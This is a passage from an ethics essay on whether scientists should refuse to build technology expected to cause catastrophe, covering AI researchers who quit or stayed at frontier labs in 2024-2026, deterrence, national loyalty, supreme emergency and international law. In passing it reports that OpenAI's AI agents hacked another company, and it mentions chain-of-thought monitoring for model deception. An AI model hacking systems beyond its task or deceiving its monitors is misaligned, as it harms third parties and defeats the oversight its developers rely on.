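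Deterrence doesn't require governments to trust each other, but it could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a government might attack because it wrongly believed a rival was about to build a superintelligence. The threat of attack would also do little to stop researchers from finding methods that need fewer computers. And deterrence works only until someone builds a superintelligence. The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter a government from using a bomb it already has, but threatening a government would not restrain an AI system it could no longer control.

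The two approaches overlap. Scher's draft agreement allows members to disrupt dangerous projects if sanctions and other pressure fail, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Both require governments to know fairly accurately what their rivals are building, and the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on would not provide that information.

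## AI researchers who left and researchers who stayed, 2024 to 2026

Private companies do most of the work towards superintelligence, so the people who have to decide whether to help are mainly their employees. Since 2024, some have resigned and publicly explained why, while others who share their fears have stayed.

### William Saunders and his principles

Saunders left OpenAI in 2024. His doubts grew while the company was drafting a policy for measuring how dangerous its AI systems were. The highest risk level, "Critical", included a system that could do AI research by itself and so start an intelligence explosion. The first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew was Critical, and a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected. OpenAI then promised not to release systems at the top two levels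 without first reducing the risk, but the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers.

Saunders had planned to leave fairly quietly. He changed his mind when he saw the agreements that OpenAI gave departing staff, which threatened them with the loss of shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current employees and began to withdraw them only after they became public. Security officials had also used a threat to silence Rotblat, in his case the threat of arrest.

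Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, quit over safety in 2024, according to a syndicated essay published by NDTV. He is now executive director of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, as Lawfare notes. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to do this by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

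After leaving, Saunders wrote down eight principles for people in a race to AGI. He preferred rules to judging each case by its likely results because people in a race may be biased, misinformed or manipulated. The first two cover any decision that could end in disaster. People should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can get, and should not impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. The next four are for the racers, who should plan how they would stop, keep accurate intelligence about their rivals, weigh the harm of losing against the dangers of the race, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation or attracting the rival's scientists. The last two are that people should not give power to anyone who can't be held accountable, and should notice when they can no longer uphold their own principles.

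Saunders wants racers to write down in advance when they would stop. They might stop when their lead is so large that they don't need to go faster, or when either side changes in a way that makes their own victory less valuable. If he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to leave as soon as Hitler was unlikely to get the bomb, which is the principle Rotblat acted on. A company that stops racing could stay open and make its existing systems more reliable instead of more intelligent.

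Whether these conditions are met depends on the rival. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Someone who joined an American company to beat China could argue that there is already some time to spare, but someone who joined Anthropic to beat OpenAI could not. If that race stays close, the first condition might never be met. That person would have to rely on the principle about imposing risks on others, which applies however close the rival is.

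### Jacob Coxon and Bilal Chughtai

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there and left the industry. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

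In posts quoted by NDTV, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but kept going because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He argued that rushing to solve alignment would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better way, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

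Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. His case therefore depends on a prediction about how companies will behave, not on an accusation of particular misconduct by Anthropic. He left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, so he gave up money to say this, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

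*I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, but Anthropic kept building AI. Coxon's resignation started a public argument, though it is hard to tell how much he influenced Amodei's essay.

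The following week Bilal Chughtai announced he had left Google DeepMind, where he had worked on safety and alignment. In a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, he wrote that he was "extremely concerned by the default trajectory of this technology". He thought AI was becoming more capable much faster than researchers were learning to align it. But he did not consider disaster inevitable, and he asked companies to coordinate to end a "manic race".

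Chughtai comes close to describing catastrophe as the default outcome. But he and Coxon both warned that AI could kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than saying it probably will. They seem to have left because the risk was far higher than they could accept. The strict refusal rule would have obliged them to leave only if they privately thought catastrophe was more likely than they said.

### Alex Turner and the Pentagon agreement

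Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says in his own account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), that he left because Google agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon without binding limits on its use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This differs from Williamson (2026), who reports in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* that Turner stood down in June over concerns similar to Coxon's.

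Federal officers killed at least two people in January, and in February Turner asked Google's executives to stop serving the American immigration agencies. Later that month the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its AI. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. In April Google signed an agreement that allowed its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions.

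Turner had a secondary worry about losing control of AI. Developers look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and he feared that a secret military data centre would have nobody trained to do this. But his main objection was to the killing and surveillance that would occur if the AI worked exactly as the government wanted. The refusal rule doesn't cover that objection, which is closer to many people's reasons for avoiding ordinary weapons work. Turner's case involved the state more directly than Coxon's, since the Pentagon was the customer and pressed for the terms, but it did not involve an expected global catastrophe.

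Before leaving, Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might give way if a few people it could hardly replace were ready to quit. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to help. Dean supported Anthropic in a court filing, but Turner doubts that he threatened to resign over Google's own agreement.

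The campaign had some effect, though it did not stop the agreement. The New York Times reported that the court filing, which other Google researchers also signed, made the company look riskier to some Pentagon officials, who remembered that it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. Turner knows of only one other person who left because of the agreement.

### Why others stay

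Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He considers present models low-risk but fears superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more worried.

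The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* says that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. But Hubinger has to decide what to do based on his own estimate, which is at least 100 times the risk that Saunders thought was probably too high for the first atomic test.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given a much fuller defence of working at Anthropic, and he names Hubinger as someone who seems right to be there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he explained why he was taking a job helping to design the character of Claude, the company's AI. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in this.

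Carlsmith thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else would build it anyway. He did not think that cures for diseases or economic growth justified the danger. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan for alignment he could find. The plan relied on either luck or getting AI systems to solve the problem, and he thought it was nowhere near good enough.

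Carlsmith nevertheless thought the good Anthropic would do probably outweighed its contribution to the race, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. A leading AI company can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, set an example for the industry and support regulation with unusual credibility. He distrusted any version of the argument that relied on the company doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

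Carlsmith also argued that a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. New employees should ordinarily expect to strengthen whatever their employer is doing. A safety researcher may be an exception, because one person's work can push in a different direction from the company. He acknowledged that such work might help and still be morally impermissible. His intuition was that it was permissible for at least some of the people he knew, though he didn't try to prove it.

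Critics of Carlsmith's essay more readily accepted his premises than his conclusion. One said it read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested he could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith agreed that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand much better how to make it safe. But he didn't want to rely on that alone, because a pause is useful mainly if someone uses the time to solve the safety problem, and he thought people inside the companies could also help bring a pause about.

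Safety researchers are a difficult case for the refusal rule because they are trying to find the missing countermeasure. If Coxon stops working on pretraining, a company loses someone who was making its models more capable. If Hubinger leaves, the company may build the same models with less understanding of them. But safety work can also help a company release its next model sooner and recruit people who would otherwise stay away. The defence of staying is strongest for research that would be useful even if the company stopped building more powerful systems, and weakest for work that mainly makes the next system ready to sell.

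Staying also protects no one unless the people who stay can influence decisions. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, tried and failed to get it a more independent legal structure, then concluded that it was better to earn Google's trust and take part in its decisions. Turner replies that none of the people in such positions secured a single binding limit in the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic, which kept its limits in a similar dispute, is a counterexample. But its leaders decided to hold out, so the episode doesn't show that ordinary employees would have prevailed against them.

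Carlsmith tried to protect his independence from Anthropic, his employer. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without its approval, except about his own work there, and planned to keep his finances secure enough that he could leave. He thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the AI race and devote itself to advocacy or published alignment research, and he wished he were more confident that it would. A reader asked what conditions would make dropping out a good idea. Saunders wants people to answer that kind of question before they join.

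### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to halt development if the company could not control the risks of its models. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. According to The Straits Times, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

The argument is sound if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and if those rivals would neither follow its example nor slow down once they could no longer learn from it. But by the same argument, the more careful company should continue at any level of danger as long as a rival is somewhat worse, even if its own system would probably cause a catastrophe. The pledge was supposed to apply in exactly that situation. Each company can also convince itself that it is the careful one. Three months earlier, Carlsmith had warned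 that voluntary policies like this are limited because companies can revise them, especially as competition intensifies.

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, Anthropic had offered by June to slow down if every rival did the same. This resembles the conditional version of the refusal rule. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. That may be too cynical, because a government could make them all slow down.

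### The July letter and the six-week delay

In an open letter at the end of July 2026, AI company employees asked the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Williamson counts more than 1,300 signatures. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's head of safety signed the letter, and that Anthropic endorsed it as a company.

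The letter showed that some researchers who had stayed also wanted to slow down. But signing it, like signing the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb, did not commit anyone to stop work. It is hard to identify anything the government did because of the letter, and in September Trump ruled out slowing down. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for two weeks in August, but only after its AI agents had hacked another company.

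On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The company also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

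Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such a large gap is plausible because rivals won't stop, and Anthropic's own researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay. The estimate comes from a model of how AI will develop, not from observation, and the group that made it wants a much longer delay. Even if the estimate is several times too low, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a few weeks at most.

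Tech Trenches raises a different doubt, which is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. In October, the company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new models in September and November, so the delay did not interrupt what it was selling.

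In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that safety requires much more time than he suggests. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

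Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is weaker than the similar pledge Anthropic dropped in February, because a company can fail to control the risks of its current models and still believe that safe AI is possible.

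This reflects a dispute about whether catastrophe is the default outcome at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but the refusal rule depends on what will happen if the work continues as planned, and careful methods that a company might adopt later are not yet part of the plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

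### Private employers and the national race

These researchers all worked for private companies, so none of them refused to work on a national programme to build superintelligence. Competition with China is only one of the reasons the companies give for haste. Amodei cites it, but he also wants to cure diseases. Coxon said Anthropic's staff mainly feared that other developers would be less responsible, and told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China.

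Refusal was easier for these researchers because they could leave a company without abandoning their country. Those who left mostly risked money and influence, whereas Alibek risked arrest. We therefore can't infer much from their resignations about what they would do if the government took over the work and asked for their help.

Some of these researchers' objections would be much weaker if Congress openly approved a national programme. Coxon complained that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal messaging system. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on everyone. Saunders wants legislators, the public and people in other countries to have a say, and criticises the Manhattan Project for not telling most of Congress about its work. A programme approved by Congress would have far more authority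 than a company does, but its engineers would know no more about controlling superintelligence. A researcher who resigned because a company had no right to take the risk might therefore reasonably join the programme, while one who resigned because nobody knows how to control the result would have the same reason to refuse.

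## Loyalty, obedience and national emergency

Researchers who leave an AI company owe it little beyond what their contracts require. A government asking the same researchers to join a national programme could appeal to stronger obligations. It could say that their fellow citizens need protection, that the researchers have been protected all their lives, that voters chose the government, and that decent people defend others from attack. These are good reasons to do ordinary defence work, but they weaken if the weapon would probably kill the people it is meant to protect.

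### What citizens owe one another

Most people think they owe more to their compatriots than to strangers abroad. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) argues that a national community has value in itself and lets its members govern themselves and pursue social justice together. He also argues that members' special duties to one another are part of what makes it a community. On this view, an engineer has a reason to protect fellow citizens that an equally skilled foreigner lacks.

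This reason no longer applies if the weapon will probably kill them. Miller also holds that a general duty to respect human rights, which includes a duty not to harm foreigners, limits partiality toward compatriots.

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) compares domestic law with international law to examine what countries owe their citizens. He finds that these special duties are mostly duties to help, and that a government often has to be more careful about harming foreigners than about harming its own citizens. It may conscript its citizens but not foreigners, and it may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' property but not property across the border. American law at the time limited the liability of a nuclear reactor's operator to $560 million. Goodin points out that if a reactor in Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, international law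 would not have recognised that limit for Canadian victims. National loyalty may therefore allow a government to ask more of its own citizens, but it doesn't allow the government to endanger everyone else.

The argument from fair return is that people shouldn't free-ride on the protection they receive. In 2001 the physicist Robert Adair replied to two letters in *Physics Today*, one of which said young scientists should shun military work. In *Defending One's Country Is Moral, Too*, he recalled giving up an exemption from military service in 1943. Machine-gun fire permanently disabled him in March 1945 while he was leading a night patrol beside the Rhine. Ten men died in his platoon, which usually had about 30. Adair believed these men had contributed to his critics' freedom to choose their own careers.

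Goodin describes the reasoning behind fair return as that of a mutual-benefit society, whose members may impose hardships on one another only if some good comes of it. The sacrifices of Adair's platoon meet this condition, but a weapon that destroys the society does not, because nobody survives to benefit. Goodin doubts that countries work this way, since the model implies that citizens owe little to severely disabled compatriots who cannot contribute and a lot to foreign workers who do. Even people who accept the model can meet their obligation through other defence work.

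The duty to defend others from attack doesn't depend on nationality, so it can also support helping an ally, but here too the defence must leave the people alive. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer discusses plans from the 1950s and 1960s to fight a limited nuclear war if the Soviet Union invaded western Europe. He writes that the dead would include many, if not most, of the people for whom the war was being fought. The countries where the war would have been fought generally opposed these plans.

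### The authority of an elected government

Democratic government would be impossible if people cooperated only with policies they liked. An engineer might therefore think that elected leaders should decide whether to build a weapon, and that refusing to help puts one person's opinion above the voters'.

A government's right to build a weapon does not give it a right to every qualified person's help. Civilians who turn down a job leave the government free to hire someone else, so they don't take the decision away from voters, as they would if they sabotaged the laboratory. If the government conscripted scientists, refusing would mean breaking the law and would need a stronger justification. An expected global catastrophe would be enough, because obeying would defeat the purpose for which people accept conscription.

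An election also gives a government less authority over a danger that voters know nothing about. Häggström argues that AI companies need democratic consent for what they are doing, and that this would require elections in which the risk was a central issue and voters understood it. A secret national programme could not meet that standard, even under a fairly elected government.

Informed voters could approve a programme, but it is not clear that a majority may risk everyone's life. People who lose a vote usually have good reason to accept the result, partly because they can try to reverse it at the next election, but they could not do so if the decision killed them. Children would also die without having had a vote.

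### Supreme emergency

Governments can also argue that ordinary moral rules do not apply when the nation's survival is at stake. Walzer's account of supreme emergency is the best-known version of this argument. He takes the phrase from Winston Churchill, who used it in 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway, through which ships carried Swedish iron ore to Germany. Walzer thinks Churchill was exaggerating, because Britain was not yet close to defeat.

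Walzer allows leaders to break the rules only when a threat is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Ordinary military defeat is not enough. Leaders must also have no other reasonable way to avoid the disaster.

Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in 1940, Britain could attack Germany only with bombers. They could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that reached their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of their aiming point. A city was about the smallest target they could reliably hit. Walzer concludes, with some hesitation, that Britain was entitled to bomb cities while a Nazi victory seemed close. He thinks that leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law but "cannot sacrifice their countrymen".

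By July 1942, as Churchill acknowledged, Soviet resistance and American help had given Britain other ways to win. The bombing continued and eventually killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Walzer believes that most of the civilians died after the emergency had passed and could no longer excuse the bombing.

Some philosophers reject even the limited exception. Igor Primoratz calls the bombing an atrocity that no argument can justify. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether a country's enemies could claim the exception too. This is a serious problem in an arms race, because if one country's scientists may build a catastrophic weapon because they can't accept a rival's victory, so may the rival's, and the world then faces two such weapons.

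Even if Walzer is right about the bombing, his argument cannot justify a weapon that will probably destroy the community it is meant to save. In *Emergency ethics* (2006), he says leaders may do what is militarily necessary only if it doesn't "produce an even worse disaster". He describes the British as wagering a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi triumph. Killing German civilians could not have ended the British nation or humanity, whereas people who build a weapon that will cause a catastrophe by default are risking the community they want to protect.

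Walzer's view of nuclear deterrence is more favorable to weapons scientists. He considers it immoral to threaten to destroy cities, but he thinks no country should have to live at the mercy of a nuclear power. He reluctantly accepts that the threat may be defensible because it helps prevent something much worse. On similar grounds he defends the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Hitler did, though he thinks the emergency that justified their work ended in November 1944, when they learned how little progress the Germans had made. But deterrence succeeds only if nobody uses the weapons, so it can't justify a weapon that would cause a disaster without anyone deciding to use it.

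### When the rival seems certain to win

The refusal rule is hardest to defend when conquest is certain and catastrophe is only probable. Suppose a country must build a new weapon or be conquered by a brutal rival. The weapon has a 60% chance of killing everyone on Earth and a 40% chance of saving the country. This case meets both of Walzer's tests, and refusing abandons fellow citizens to a terrible fate when the weapon might have saved them.

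A rough calculation shows how bad someone would have to consider conquest to prefer the gamble. If survival in freedom has a value of 0 and human extinction a value of −100, building a weapon with a 60% chance of killing everyone is worth 0.6 × (−100), or −60. Refusing is worth whatever value the person gives to conquest, so building is better only if conquest is more than 60% as bad as extinction. If the weapon had a 90% chance of killing everyone, conquest would have to be more than 90% as bad. With a 10% chance, the threshold would fall to 10%, and many people would take the gamble. But then extinction would not be the expected result, so the strict rule wouldn't apply, though people with a low risk limit might still refuse.

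Unlike the earlier example of two countries racing to superintelligence, this one assumes that the rival can win without endangering humanity.

Few conquests have been 60% as bad as the death of everyone on Earth. Walzer says it is hard to imagine that anyone who used the slogan "Better dead than Red" truly preferred a nuclear holocaust to the expansion of Soviet power. Conquered countries can also recover. Germany occupied Norway in 1940, and Norway was free again five years later. The gamble is more reasonable if the conqueror intends to exterminate the population, or could use superintelligence to make a dictatorship permanent. It would be hard to blame citizens who face extermination for risking their own lives on a weapon that would probably kill them, because they have little to lose.

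But the weapon would also risk the lives of billions of people whom the conqueror doesn't threaten. This seems to me the best reason to keep the rule even here. Anyone who accepts the rule has to admit that it may have a terrible consequence, because people who follow it could lose their country when a gamble could have saved it.

### Risking other countries' lives

A government may reply that it is defending those other countries too. Churchill argued similarly that Norway should not stand in Britain's way, because Britain was fighting for all small nations and Norway would be among Germany's next victims. Walzer agrees that the Norwegians had good reason to join the war, but he thinks the choice was theirs. In his view, even if they were short-sighted or selfish to stay out, Britain could not treat them as "the resources of the righteous".

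Britain mined Norwegian waters on 8 April 1940, and Germany, which had learned of the British plans, invaded the next day. Many Norwegian soldiers died, Norway spent the rest of the war under occupation, and Germany kept its supply of ore. Walzer allows leaders to override the rights of neutral countries in a true supreme emergency, so he would not give outsiders an absolute veto. But a global catastrophe could kill every Norwegian, far more than the limited number the mines endangered.

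Häggström compares the leaders of AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. Häggström explains that seeking consent from everyone a dangerous project might kill, as doctors do with patients before an operation, doesn't work for whole populations. If every person has a veto, a single objector can stop any large project, and technological progress comes to a halt. If people can't opt out, some will bear the risk without having consented, so calling the result informed consent is misleading.

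Häggström therefore relies on democratic consent. That may be enough for a dam or a power station whose effects stay within one country, but not for a weapon that endangers the world. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out nearly everyone at risk. An agreement among many governments would have much better authority, though some of those governments don't represent their own people, and none of them can ask future generations for their consent.

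Countries already impose some risks on foreigners without asking, for example by burning coal or flying aircraft over them. These risks are usually small for any one person, most countries impose similar ones on each other, and a government can compensate the victims of an accident. A global catastrophe might leave nobody to pay compensation or receive it.

### Broader refusals

Some people would refuse to build such a weapon because their principles rule out much other weapons work as well. Pacifists reject all war, so they would also refuse to design a rifle. The philosopher John Forge accepts that defence can justify some wars, but he considers all weapons research wrong. He argues that research produces designs that people can use long after the war that prompted them. Since researchers cannot know who will use the designs or why, he concludes that a present need for defence can't justify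 creating them.

This is a good reason for weapons designers to consider who might use their work after the first customer. But a general ban seems too strong, because a country under attack may need a new weapon to save people who would otherwise certainly die, and future victims of aggression may use the same design to defend themselves. Forge's argument depends on how little researchers know about the future, whereas the refusal rule applies when they have good evidence of what will happen.

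Some institutions have also renounced military research. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Science Council of Japan promised in 1950 never to do research for war. The council reaffirmed this in 2017, after the defence ministry began funding university projects. The founding convention of CERN, the European physics laboratory, says that the laboratory will have no concern with military work. These policies keep research open to other countries and apply to harmless military projects as well as dangerous ones.

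The Göttingen Eighteen, a group of West German nuclear scientists, were closer to the refusal rule. In April 1957 they objected to plans to give their country's new army tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use. The group included Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission; Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on the wartime German reactor; and Max Born, who had refused to work on the Allied bomb. Some had already written privately to the authorities.

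Their statement, which appears in English as the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, said that each tactical weapon would be about as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb. It added that hydrogen bombs could probably wipe out the whole West German population by spreading radioactivity, and that the signatories knew of no technical way to protect so many people. In another translation, *Göttingen Declaration* (1957), they said that none of them would take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons "in any way". They promised to continue working on peaceful atomic energy.

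In this statement, the Eighteen did not argue from pacifist principle. They conceded that fear of the hydrogen bomb helped to keep the peace and protect freedom, but thought it unreliable in the long run. They said they were not competent to advise the great powers, but argued that a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by renouncing nuclear weapons.

A critic could fairly accuse the Eighteen of some free-riding, since American troops in West Germany already had tactical nuclear weapons and the country benefited from a deterrent that the Eighteen would not help to build. But they believed that a German nuclear force would make Germans less safe, and people don't owe their country work that they reasonably believe will endanger it. They also told their government in advance that it could not count on their help, which the American advisers of 1949 had not done.

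The refusal rule did not require the Eighteen to refuse. West German tactical weapons would have been dangerous, but building them was not expected to cause a global catastrophe, and the threat of retaliation was a countermeasure of sorts. Their objection to all nuclear weapons was much broader than the refusal rule but much narrower than Forge's position.

A person can therefore accept the refusal rule and still work on radar, serve in the infantry as Adair did, or even help maintain a nuclear deterrent, since all of these are ways of protecting fellow citizens.

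### What the law says

Nazi defendants at Nuremberg argued that they had only followed orders, but the judges rejected this defence. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission summarised the principles behind the trial in its *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles*, which includes the tribunal's finding that "individuals have international duties which transcend the national obligations of obedience". Under these principles, people who commit an international crime are responsible for it even if their government ordered it, provided that they had a real moral choice. Under another judgment, reproduced by the Mazal Library, a soldier who kills a person he knows to be innocent can't excuse himself by saying that refusal would have meant a few days' confinement.

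These principles support the idea that obedience has limits, but they give a weapons scientist much weaker grounds for refusing than people sometimes assume. They cover only crimes against peace, war crimes, crimes against humanity, and complicity in them. Building a dangerous weapon is not itself one of these crimes. People who knowingly helped to arm a war of aggression might be guilty of complicity, because planning such a war is a crime against peace. But the Commission understood the crime of waging such a war to apply only to senior officers and officials.

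Crimes against humanity can include acts against a government's own population, but the Commission's definition covers murder, extermination and similar acts only when they are connected with an aggressive war or a war crime. A government that destroyed its people while trying to protect them would probably fall outside it. The Nuremberg Principles also set out when a court may punish people for taking part in a crime, but they don't protect people who refuse from losing their jobs.

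Conscientious objection usually means refusing compulsory military service. Civilians can normally turn down weapons work without an exemption, so the harder question is what happens to those already doing it. *General comment No. 25* (2020), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, comes closest to recognising a right for them. It interprets a human rights treaty that requires governments to respect the freedom of research, which the committee says includes researchers' freedom to question the ethics of a project and to withdraw "if their conscience so dictates". A government may limit this freedom only by law, for the general welfare, and no more than necessary.

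UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018) sets out the rights and responsibilities of all researchers, whether they work for a state or a company, and of the technicians and students who support their research. Its preamble warns that people can use science to prepare for mass destruction.

Neither document gives a scientist much practical protection. Both set out what governments should do, and neither guarantees that people who withdraw will keep their salary, security clearance or chance of another job. The United States has signed but never ratified the treaty that the committee interprets. A right to withdraw also doesn't include a right to reveal secrets, so people who refuse may still be unable to explain why, as Rotblat was when he left Los Alamos.

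### When to trust officials

The most practical objection to the refusal rule is that ordinary citizens are poor judges of secret technical risks. Officials may have intelligence reports and test results that nobody else has seen. Citizens who guess at a rival's progress will often be wrong, and a country whose engineers all relied on such guesses might be unable to defend itself. Deferring to officials is therefore sensible for most weapons, especially if a mistake would be limited and the government could correct it later.

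Deference is less sensible when officials are judging their own programme. In a history of German science included by Altmann and colleagues, Mark Walker and Monika Renneberg recall that Hitler publicly insisted in the 1930s that he wanted peace and was rearming only to protect Germany. Once war began, most scientists, including opponents of Nazism, were either conscripted or found war research to do. The KGB gave Soviet weapons scientists similarly unreliable briefings about the United States.

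Walzer compares a claim of supreme emergency to a murder trial in which the defendant could face execution. Jurors should not convict a defendant who is only 51% likely to be guilty, and leaders should not break fundamental rules unless the evidence of an emergency is overwhelming. He says we should be sceptical of leaders who are convinced too easily, and warns that people at war exaggerate their own side's benefits and play down or ignore the enemy's losses. Officials may be right that a rival is about to win and that their own weapon is fairly safe, but both claims suit people who already want to build it, so someone else should check them.

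People who refuse don't need overwhelming evidence. Walzer's high standard protects innocent people whose rights a government wants to override, and refusing a job doesn't override anyone's rights. But a vague fear isn't enough, because a mistaken refusal may harm fellow citizens. Häggström says AI developers must show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they release it. If they can't, that is a good reason to delay the release, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is the expected result, as the strict refusal rule requires.

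Good evidence that a weapon would cause a catastrophe starts with a specific account of how it would do so, and reasons to expect this if the work went ahead as planned. Qualified people with no stake in the programme should have tried to find a mistake in the account, and others should have looked for a countermeasure without success. The case against mirror bacteria meets much of this standard, although critics still dispute some of the biology. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere did not meet it after Bethe and his colleagues had done their calculations. A Los Alamos employee who had heard only a rumour about burning air would have been right to trust them.

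If independent experts remain divided, people should be less confident in their own view, even if they are experts themselves. If they then no longer expect a catastrophe, they may still refuse because the risk is higher than they are willing to accept.

The Göttingen Eighteen spoke confidently about what nuclear weapons could do, which was their own subject, and left the policies of the great powers to others. Most people who work on a secret programme know much less than the Eighteen did, but they can still ask their superiors what will happen if the weapon works as planned, what would contain a disaster, and whether anyone outside the programme has checked the answers. Officials may have to keep the details secret, but they could let independent scientists with security clearance examine them. If officials refuse even that, employees have much less reason to rely on their assurances.

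## "If I refuse, someone else will build it"

A scientist might expect a weapon to cause a catastrophe, distrust the officials who deny it, and still take the job. The usual defence is the replaceability argument, that refusing achieves nothing because someone else will do the same work. "Someone else" could mean a rival country, as Bethe feared when he returned to work on the hydrogen bomb, or the next applicant for the job. The second version can be true even without a foreign rival, because the programme can still hire another worker.

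### George and the keener chemist

The argument is most persuasive when the replacement would do more harm than the person refusing would have done. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of living on his wife's earnings is harming the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare.

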